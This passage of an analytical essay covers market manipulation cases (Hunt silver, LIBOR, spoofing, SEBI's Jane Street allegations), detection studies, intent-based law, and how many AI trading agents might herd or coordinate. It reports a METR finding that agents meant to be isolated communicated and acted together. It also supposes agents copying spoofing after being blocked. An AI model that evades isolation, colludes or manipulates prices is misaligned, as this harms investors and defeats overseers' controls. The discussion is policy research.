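During 1979, the Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt and their partners bought silver and silver futures until they controlled well over 100 million ounces. A silver future is a promise to deliver silver on a set date. The Hunts took delivery on many of their contracts, so the sellers had to find silver when the Hunts already held much of the deliverable supply. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980.

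It is hard to say how much of that rise the Hunts caused. Inflation was high, and crises in Iran and Afghanistan were drawing people to precious metals. Gold, which can serve as a rough control, rose from about 230 to 850 dollars over the same period. If silver had risen by the same proportion, it would have peaked at about 22 dollars. But silver usually swings more than gold, so the Hunts may not have caused all of the difference.

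The corner did not last. High prices led people to sell coins and cutlery for melting, and in January 1980 New York's Commodity Exchange limited positions and then stopped most traders from opening new ones. By late March the price had fallen below $11. The Hunts had borrowed heavily and could not meet their brokers' demands for cash, so banks lent them $1.1 billion. In 1988 a New York jury found that the Hunts had conspired to manipulate the market and awarded more than $130 million to Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that had lost money on silver futures.

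### Reporting a false interest rate

LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other, and it determined the payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives. Each day, a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow. When the dollar panel had 16 members, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight.

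This limited one bank's influence without removing it. Suppose the honest reports are 3.00, 3.01 and so on up to 3.15 per cent, which gives a LIBOR of 3.075. If the bank at 3.08 reports 3.20 instead, its report drops out, the 3.12 report moves into the middle group, and LIBOR rises to 3.080. On contracts covering 100 billion dollars for three months, that difference is worth 1.25 million dollars. If the bank at 3.07 also reports 3.20, LIBOR rises to 3.0875, so two banks together have more than twice the effect of one.

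A trader who buys shares to raise a settlement price usually loses money on the shares, but a false report costs nothing unless someone detects it. Banks misreported their borrowing rates for two reasons, which correspond to the two halves of the definition of manipulation used so far. Derivatives traders asked colleagues to adjust the reports to suit their contracts, and during the financial crisis some banks reported low rates to avoid appearing to be in trouble. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 over both practices, and penalties across all banks totaled roughly $9 billion.

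Appeal courts overturned several convictions of individual traders. In 2022 a US appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it reported. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a report influenced by trading interests could not be honest. The jury should have decided for itself whether the report was honest. Courts had extensive written evidence of what traders wanted but still struggled to decide whether a reported opinion was false.

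### Orders that the trader means to cancel

A spoofer misleads other traders with orders instead of trades. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten gold contracts slightly above the current price. The trader offers them at that price, then places visible orders to buy 200 just below the market. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, someone buys the ten contracts, and the trader cancels the orders for 200. The false orders cost nothing unless someone fills them before the trader can cancel.

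In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed precious metals and Treasury markets over about eight years. A jury convicted two of its former metals traders in 2022, after former colleagues testified against them. The testimony mattered because honest traders also cancel most of their orders, for instance when the price moves. If a learning algorithm had placed the orders, there might have been no colleague who could testify about why they were placed.

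### Trading shares to profit on options

India's Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 banks. Traders can buy options that gain value when the index rises (calls) or falls (puts). On 17 January 2024, when a set of these options expired, the options market was 353 times as large as the market for the underlying shares, measured by the exposure traded. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. Anyone who could move the share prices would also move the index, which traders in the much larger options market relied on as a signal.

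The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty index. Its interim order, circulated by the National Stock Exchange of India as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), describes two patterns. In one, the firm allegedly bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index, while using options to bet on a fall. It then sold the shares and futures later in the day. The order lists 15 days of such trading. On 17 January 2024, the firm bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures and built up an options position equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees' worth of the index. It made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

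In SEBI's account, the morning purchases misled options traders into selling puts too cheaply and paying too much for calls, and the afternoon sales then raised the value of Jane Street's options. The options position was about seven times the size of the share and futures purchases, far more than a manipulator needs in the earlier example of contracts tied to a price. A 1 per cent fall in the index would have earned Jane Street roughly 3.2 billion rupees on the options, more than the 2 billion it lost on shares and futures over all 15 days.

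On six other days, the firm allegedly traded heavily near the close to move the index in favour of its expiring options. This tactic works even if nobody misreads the price. Three of those days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm about its trading. SEBI put the unlawful gains on all 21 days at 48.4 billion rupees, or 570 million dollars by Fortune's (2025) conversion.

### Jane Street's defence

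Jane Street told its staff that this was "basic index arbitrage trading", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, *US trading firm Jane Street to contest India ban*. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. *More than arb*, an article in a trade publication, supports part of this defence. It reports that when trading opened on 17 January 2024, options prices implied an index level more than 500 points above the one implied by share prices.

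The option prices in SEBI's own table allow a check, because they imply a level for the index. Buying a call and selling a put, both with an exercise price of 47,000, amounts to agreeing to buy the index at 47,000 when the options expire. The implied level is therefore 47,000 plus the call price minus the put price.

| End of minute | Index | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
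| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The gap was real, and an arbitrageur would have bought shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did. This call's price also fell from 480 to 308 rupees while the index rose, so the rising index was not pushing it up in these minutes. But calls might have fallen further without Jane Street's purchases.

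Arbitrage doesn't explain the size of the options position. An arbitrageur would sell about one rupee of index exposure for each rupee of shares bought. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street sold about 15 rupees of exposure for each rupee it spent on the six largest bank stocks and their futures. It also built more than 70 per cent of the morning's options position after 9:22, by which time the gap had almost closed. A source quoted in *More than arb* said the firm was running parallel strategies. If so, the extra exposure could have been a separate bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal unless the firm also bought shares to get a better price for it.

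SEBI's main measure of price impact shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but it is weak evidence of how far the firm moved prices. SEBI took the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it, then added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, this gives an upward impact of 1,653 rupees on a share that cost about 990, and a downward impact of 1,659 rupees for the rest of the market. If a buyer always pays 100.05, other people always sell at 100.00, and the two kinds of trade alternate, the buyer's measured impact after a thousand rounds is 50 rupees, even though the price has not changed overall.

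Jane Street's lawyer has argued that the stocks moved regardless of its trades and even rose when it sold, according to *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. This doesn't show that the trades had no effect, because the stocks might have risen more if the firm had not sold. Comparing the days when Jane Street traded with similar days when it did not would be more informative.

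The firm also says that surveillance reports by the exchange and by SEBI itself found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 12 of the 21 days in SEBI's order.

SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in July 2025 and lifted the ban after the firm deposited the money, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. On 6 October 2026, SEBI's lawyer said the investigation was continuing and Jane Street had not yet replied to the interim order (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026). The firm's appeals concern access to documents. The tribunal finished hearing them on 21 October and reserved its decision (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). No court or tribunal had decided whether the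 firm manipulated the market.

### Evidence from many cases

*Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) studied enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1990 to 2001. The stocks were mostly small and hard to trade in large amounts. The accused were typically people who could plausibly have had information, such as company insiders and brokers. This fits Allen and Gale's theory, in which an uninformed speculator profits because others suspect the speculator is informed. Prices, trading volume and volatility rose during the manipulation, and prices fell afterwards.

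Aggarwal and Wu also argue that manipulation can become easier when more traders are looking for information, because those traders compete to buy whatever an informed person seems to be buying. These traders normally make prices more accurate, but in this model they can make prices less accurate. Many AI agents looking for informed trades to copy could have the same effect.

*Measuring closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2007) collected cases in which traders had manipulated closing prices. Returns, trading activity and the gap between buying and selling prices all rose near the close. Prices reversed the next morning, too late to affect any contract that had settled at the close.

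Researchers can also look for manipulation that no regulator has identified. In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) studied the VIX, an index of expected US stock market volatility. Its settlement value depends on the prices of many stock-index options, including thinly traded ones that pay out only after a large market move. Each option's weight depends on the inverse square of its exercise price, so if exercise prices are equally spaced, a put at half the level of the stock index has four times as much weight per dollar of its price as one at the full level. A trader with a large VIX contract could buy a few cheap options to raise the contract's settlement value.

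Griffin and Shams found that trading in these options jumped at the moment of settlement. The increase occurred only in the out-of-the-money options used in the calculation, and was larger for options with more influence on the result.

BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* describes an innocent explanation for the jump in options volume from Cboe, the exchange that runs the VIX. Traders whose VIX futures are expiring may want to keep their exposure to volatility, so they buy the options that replace it. A manipulator would buy the same options, so the jump in volume fits either explanation. Griffin and Shams therefore compared puts with calls, examined the number of open contracts around settlement, and looked at a similar European index with a different settlement procedure. They concluded that the results fitted manipulation but not hedging or coordinated trading for liquidity. This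 makes the innocent explanation less likely, but it doesn't identify a manipulator or show that one held VIX contracts.

### What detected cases leave out

These records show that large traders manipulate prices. Most known cases are in thin markets or involve traders with something to gain elsewhere. A market can also be thin only relative to the contracts that depend on it. The Bank Nifty index consists of shares in some of India's largest banks, yet trading in those shares was tiny compared with trading in the index's options.

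The records can't show how common manipulation is, because they include only the cases that someone noticed. Suppose there are 200 schemes in small stocks and 200 in large ones. If regulators catch one in five of the small-stock schemes and one in a hundred of the large-stock schemes, they will record 40 cases in small stocks and two in large ones. Manipulation would seem twenty times as common in small stocks, though it is equally common in both.

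Manipulation is hard to detect even when researchers know which days to look for. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tested several methods on 209 trading days, ten of which SEBI had identified in the Jane Street case. On some of those ten days, the alleged manipulation was concentrated in the last hour and hardly showed in the path of the index. On others, it looked much like ordinary volatility. The labels are SEBI's allegations, not established findings, so when a method misses a day, either the method or SEBI could be wrong.

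### Laws that depend on intent

Most US manipulation offences depend on what the trader meant to do or knowingly risked. The table summarises the main rules.

| US rule | Mental state required |
|---|---|
| Manipulating a commodity price | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| Fraud-based manipulation of commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing in futures markets | Intent to cancel the order when placing it |
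| Trading to raise or lower a security's price | The purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Securities fraud, including manipulation | Intent to deceive, or severe recklessness in most courts |

The US futures regulator said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough for spoofing.

These rules are hard to apply to an algorithm that learns to manipulate by itself. If a firm trained an agent to reduce trading costs and the agent discovered profitable round trips, the engineers would not have intended to create an artificial price, and the law does not attribute intent to software. Prosecutors might still prove recklessness if the firm had seen signs of manipulation in testing and used the agent anyway. A firm that had never tested for manipulation would be harder to convict, unless a court found the failure to test reckless.

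Courts usually infer intent from trading patterns and messages. In the Jane Street case, SEBI relied on the pattern, arguing that large purchases which the firm reversed at a loss on the same day made no economic sense on their own. It concluded that the firm's trading systems "were clearly designed to reverse" them. That conclusion would not hold if an algorithm had learned the pattern by trial and error, because nobody would have designed it.

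Losses on one side of a trade can also be innocent, since a hedge normally loses money when the position it protects gains. Across all its Indian trading from January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street lost about 77 billion rupees on shares and futures and made 433 billion on index options. The 18 days on which SEBI alleges manipulation account for less than 3 per cent of those losses. Either the firm regularly lost money on hedges, or there was much more manipulation than SEBI has alleged so far.

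EU law relies less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a trade or order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent, but member states have to make manipulation a crime only when it is intentional and serious. Separate EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and have controls to prevent market abuse.

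Indian law combines both approaches. One provision SEBI cited covers "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading. Another covers any act that amounts to manipulating a price or benchmark, and doesn't mention knowledge.

Some regulators have begun to address AI directly. In February 2025, SEBI made the firms it regulates responsible for the output of any AI tools they use. In June 2025 it proposed that they also test and monitor their AI models and keep records of them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI systems might manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge, and might learn to cause market stress in order to profit from it. These steps make it harder for a firm to blame its software, but they don't define which trades are manipulative.

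### Judging trades by their effects

One alternative is to hold firms liable for what their algorithms do to a market, regardless of intent. Accidental manipulation harms the people who lose money as much as deliberate manipulation does. A firm is also better placed than its victims to test its algorithm, but a law based on intent may discourage testing because the results could become evidence against the firm.

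The main objection to an effects test is that every large trade affects prices. An investor who buys on an honest but mistaken forecast can push a price as far from the truth as a manipulator can. An arbitrageur has to move prices to close a gap like the one in the Bank Nifty options. A court would also need to know what the price would have been without the trades, which SEBI's measure of impact does not show. Firms that feared liability might trade less, which could make prices less accurate.

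Kyle and Viswanathan's definition would avoid some of these problems, because a scheme counts as manipulation only if it both makes prices less accurate and makes trading harder for others. The arbitrageur would not count as a manipulator, since closing the gap makes prices more accurate. But the court would still have to estimate both effects, and some deception that harms the people who trade on it would fall outside the definition.

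Another possibility is to keep the idea of purpose but look for it in the algorithm, which investigators can rerun, unlike a human trader's decision. They could test whether it would still make the trade as a price-taker by putting it in a simulated market where its orders don't affect prices or other traders, and letting it learn this. An informed investor or an arbitrageur would want to trade at least as much there, because in a real market, moving the price only makes its trades more expensive. A manipulator would stop buying shares to raise a settlement price, and a spoofer would have no reason to place false orders.

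This would work only if the firm had kept the program and its training data, and if the simulation was otherwise realistic. It could also clear an algorithm that had moved prices by accident, which supporters of an effects test would consider a failure.

Regulators can also limit how much a trader could gain, without judging any particular trade. In October 2025, SEBI began capping each trader's net position in options on a single index at 50 billion rupees during the day. Jane Street's options position on the morning of 17 January 2024 was more than six times that size. A cap is much easier to enforce than a rule about intent or effects, but it also restricts traders who don't plan to manipulate prices. It offers little protection in smaller markets, where a trader can move prices with far less money. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related firms of distorting the prices of smaller,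 less liquid stocks with futures trades to profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

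## Whether many small AI agents can act as one large trader

A cap on each trader's position restrains a single large firm. A thousand AI agents trading for a thousand clients could each stay far below the cap and still move the price together. How serious this is depends on how much AI agents trade and what makes them trade alike.

### How much AI agents trade

Most financial firms in Britain now use AI agents, but very few let them act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from a survey the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026.

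| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These are shares of firms, not of trades, so a bank whose agent files expense claims counts the same as one whose agent buys bonds. Other surveys give much higher shares. In a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, cited by CIO Dive, 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy, or about 58 per cent of all the firms. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently, since an agent that can act only within set restrictions might count as autonomous in one and not in the other.

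The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, reports that use of such agents "continued to appear limited" where a failure could threaten the whole financial system. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, similarly reports that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they are not neutral judges of whether software can replace them.

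According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US brokerage Public began offering trading agents to ordinary investors on 31 March 2026. Robinhood followed with share trading on 27 May, and Coinbase and SoFi launched theirs in June. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about these products. They asked who is responsible when an agent causes harm, and raised the possibility that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades.

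Much larger estimates of AI's role in markets usually measure something else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) put the share of equity trading done by algorithms at 60 to 80 per cent, but they cite studies from 2011 and 2014, long before language-model agents. They also estimate from the growing similarity of investors' holdings that about 70 per cent of institutional investors have adopted AI, but holdings can become more alike for other reasons, such as the spread of index funds.

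The Bank's public warnings have still become stronger. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He was describing what agents could do, so his warning is compatible with the committee's view that they do little of importance yet.

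### Similar models that react alike

Agents don't need a common owner, or any contact with each other, to move a price together. Suppose $N$ agents each place an order, which may be a purchase or a sale, with a standard deviation of $s$ shares. If every pair of orders has a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$s\sqrt{N+N(N-1)\,r}.$$

For 1,000 agents this gives the following results.

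| Correlation between any two orders | Standard deviation of the total, as a multiple of one order's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 548 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

If agents trade independently, their orders mostly cancel out. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.001 between any two agents' orders about doubles the variance of the total, yet it would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two agents. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the total is more than half what it would be if one trader had placed every order.

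How much correlated orders affect the price depends on whether market makers expect the correlation. In the earlier example of Kyle's market, noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, which creates price noise of 2 dollars at a price impact of 0.002 dollars per share. Suppose these noise traders are 1,000 independent agents, and they all switch to similar models, so that the correlation between their orders rises from 0 to 0.3. Their total order now has a standard deviation of about 17,300 shares. If market makers keep the old pricing rule, the price noise rises to about 35 dollars. If they learn of the correlation and follow Kyle's formula, they cut the price impact to about 0.00012 dollars per share, and the noise returns to 2 dollars.

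By this reasoning, herding does the most damage when it is new. But Kyle's model assumes that market makers don't mind risk. Real market makers might withdraw if they suddenly had to take the other side of 17,000 shares instead of 1,000, which would make prices move more.

Each of these agents follows its own client's instructions without manipulating anything, and may have no information that others are doing the same. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they all responded the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee makes the same point about agents that manage people's savings. If they all moved deposits to the same bank in response to the same news, they could drain other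 banks before anyone had time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Spreading clients across several leading models may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

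However, those are answers to test questions, whereas an order also depends on a client's budget, goals and existing investments. Ouyang and Sui's simulated share markets also provide contrary evidence, since some models produced large bubbles while others kept the price close to the true value. The correlation of 0.3 used above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for real trading agents.

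In Meng and Chen's model, each AI-driven investor sees the asset's true value plus an error, part of which all AI systems share. They estimate the weight on the shared part at about 0.60, using the holdings that 10,957 institutional investors reported to US regulators between 2013 and 2024. If the shared and individual errors have equal variance, any two investors' errors have a correlation of 0.36. Meng and Chen conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger.

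This conclusion requires both correlated errors and AI predictions that feed back into the fundamentals they forecast. Without that feedback, the model produces extra volatility but does not amplify extreme losses. Meng and Chen estimate the strength of the feedback only indirectly, from how long prices stay away from fundamental value. They also say AI adoption erodes market depth, the market's ability to absorb orders without a large price change. Yet in their formula for price impact, each order moves the price less as correlated AI traders become more common, which means depth increases.

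One of Meng and Chen's tests bears directly on herding. If AI-driven investors make the same mistakes in calm and turbulent markets, the spread of returns among them should be about the same in both. Their spread was 1.08 times as large in turbulent periods as in calm ones, a difference that could easily be chance. For the human-driven group, it was 1.41 times as large. Meng and Chen acknowledge that quarterly data and few crises limit what this test can show.

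Lyft's shares jumped 67 per cent in after-hours trading because of a typing error. The episode illustrates how a false signal can move a price when many traders read it the same way at the same time, even if nobody meant to mislead them. It doesn't show that AI agents were responsible.

A manipulator could produce such a signal deliberately. In the earlier example with feedback traders, someone who bought 1,000 shares to start a rise needed other people to buy more than 1,000 afterwards. A thousand agents each buying two shares in response would be enough, and the manipulator would make 2,000 dollars. If the agents used dissimilar models, some would probably sell as the price rose. Herding can make manipulation profitable for an outsider even when no agent in the herd is a manipulator.

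Regulators are mostly studying the herding itself. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on it. The Bank's Project Logos, run jointly with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) reports that officials are also considering "circuit breakers" that would limit or stop trading across a market if AI models caused a crash. A halt can interrupt herding even if nobody knows why the agents are acting alike, but it would do little about a manipulator who moved a price by 2 per cent.

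### One provider behind many clients

The situation changes if one provider directs the agents for the benefit of its clients as a group. Suppose an asset trades at $100, each share bought raises the price by $0.002, and 1,000 agents all forecast a value of $104. The table compares agents that decide separately, each allowing for its own price impact, with a controller that decides for all of them. It assumes market makers don't change their pricing rule.

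| | Shares bought | Price | Combined profit if the asset is worth 104 | Combined loss if it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate agents | 1,998 | 104.00 | $8 | $7,984 |
| One controller | 1,000 | 102.00 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The separate agents compete away almost all of the profit because each ignores how much its purchases cost the others. The controller counts that cost and buys half as much. For the same reason, Pinter's common controller departs further from price-taking as its share of the economy grows.

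These two kinds of "acting as one" therefore have opposite effects on how much of the forecast enters the price. Separate agents with the same forecast put nearly all of it into the price, which makes the price more accurate if the forecast is right and less accurate if it is wrong. A common controller holds back and puts in only half, so a wrong forecast distorts the price less.

Common control becomes more worrying when clients hold contracts tied to the price. Suppose each of the 1,000 clients holds ten contracts that pay the amount by which the price exceeds 100 at settlement. By the earlier formula, a client acting alone can gain at most 5 cents by buying shares to raise the price, which wouldn't cover the fees. A controller acting for all of them could buy 5,000 shares, lift the price to 110, and make 50,000 dollars after losses on the shares, or 50 dollars per client. Pooling makes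 the gain per client a thousand times larger, so manipulation can become worthwhile even when no client would profit from it alone.

Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that an AI agent that buys for many shoppers can get better terms by threatening to take all their business elsewhere. Those terms attract more shoppers, which gives the agent more leverage. The shoppers need not be buying the same product. An agent that represents 20 per cent of torch buyers, 15 per cent of tomato buyers and 10 per cent of mug buyers can bargain over all three with a shop that sells them all. These shares are too low to trigger most rules against monopolies, and the shoppers have not conspired, since each picked the agent that got the best deals.

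Agranat and Gal make a legal argument and do not measure how much leverage any agent has. Their feedback loop also fits shopping better than trading on forecasts. In the table, the controller earns 2,000 dollars however many clients share it, so each new client reduces the others' profit. With the side contracts, the gain per client grows with every client who joins. Of these two ways to make money in a financial market, a provider's size helps its clients more with manipulation.

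Pooling can also help people. Agranat and Gal note that an agent representing many buyers can counterbalance a dominant seller, though a dominant agent might keep the savings for itself.

Agents from the same provider aren't necessarily under common control. If the provider's model handles each client separately, the clients just have similar agents. From outside, this can be hard to tell apart from common control. Robinhood classifies the agents that customers connect to their accounts as third-party tools, and states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. The Financial Policy Committee wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Such tracing would show that a thousand orders came from one provider's agents, but not whether the orders were coordinated. An investigator with access to the software could test for coordination by changing some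 clients' positions and seeing whether the agent's orders for other clients changed.

### Agents that coordinate among themselves

Agents with different owners might try to match the controller's result by agreeing to limit their purchases. In the example above, each would buy one share and earn 2 dollars. But an agent that broke the agreement and bought 500 shares would earn about 500 dollars. Its extra purchases would raise the price by only 1 dollar, which other agents could easily mistake for ordinary noise. Green identified the same difficulty in large markets. Agents could keep such an agreement more easily if they could communicate and prove to each other what they had ordered.

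AI agents can communicate even when nobody has arranged it. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published an investigation of agents that had taken part in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated anyway, and many went on to act together.

The failure of isolation in METR's study is the finding that applies best to trading agents. A firm that runs many trading agents, or a provider that runs them for many clients, can't assume that they decide separately just because they were designed to. The finding is much weaker evidence about agents that work for rival firms, because the agents METR studied came from one company, worked on the same evaluation, and none of them lost the equivalent of 500 dollars by cooperating.

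Bad behaviour might also spread without any plan. If a trading firm lets its agents read each other's records, and one agent makes money by placing orders it means to cancel, the others might copy it. They might continue even after the firm blocks the first agent's orders. This seems less likely between firms, because exchanges don't normally reveal who placed an order or why.

Even if manipulation did spread this way, it would produce many small manipulators, not necessarily one large one. Each might place false orders for its own profit and interfere with the others. Their effects would add up only if they happened to push the price in the same direction at the same time, as similar models might.

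There is little evidence on whether a thousand competing AI traders would coordinate, because the evidence on coordination in markets comes from far smaller groups. The language-model sellers that kept prices high without an agreement were in groups of two to five. Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, had up to 400 agents, but the researchers used it to test how shopping agents chose among sellers, not whether agents coordinated.

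### Rankings, predictions and other signals without a price

Many shared signals other than prices, such as search rankings, product ratings and published forecasts, also affect what large numbers of people do. Price impact can't measure a firm's influence over these signals, and market share can be hard to define where the service is free.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure that needs neither prices nor a definition of the market. Let $U$ be a population and $F$ the set of actions open to a firm, such as different ways of ranking products. For each person $u$, let $z(u)$ be what they do now and $z_f(u)$ what they would do if the firm took action $f$. The firm's performative power is

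$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

This is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause, where "dist" is the chosen measure of how much one person's behaviour has changed.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant serves 200 of 1,000 shoppers, and its provider could get half of those 200 to buy a different product by changing how it ranks products. If a changed purchase counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, the provider's performative power is 0.1 over all the shoppers and 0.5 over its own users, so anyone who quotes the figure has to say which population it covers.

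A firm with very little performative power is like a price-taker. It can't gain much by steering people, so it does best to treat their behaviour as given and predict it. A firm with a lot of performative power may profit more from changing what people do than from predicting it. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues show that monopolies have the most performative power and that competition and outside options reduce it.

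Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the idea in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' search results at random, as if the search engine had changed its ranking, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by roughly 40 per cent. Because the extension made the change at random, lower relevance can't explain the drop.

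AI shoppers may be easier to steer than people. In Magentic Marketplace, shopping agents running on older models mostly took the first offer they received. A marketplace that controlled which offer arrived first would have had a great deal of influence over what they bought.

Performative power measures how much a firm could change people's behavior, whether or not it would mislead them. For example, a search engine that improves its ranking changes what people click on. The definition also assumes a single decision-maker, which fits a provider that controls many agents but fits a thousand independent agents with similar models much less well. Each of those agents has almost no performative power alone. A figure for the whole group would describe what they could achieve if they chose an action together, which they may have no way of doing.
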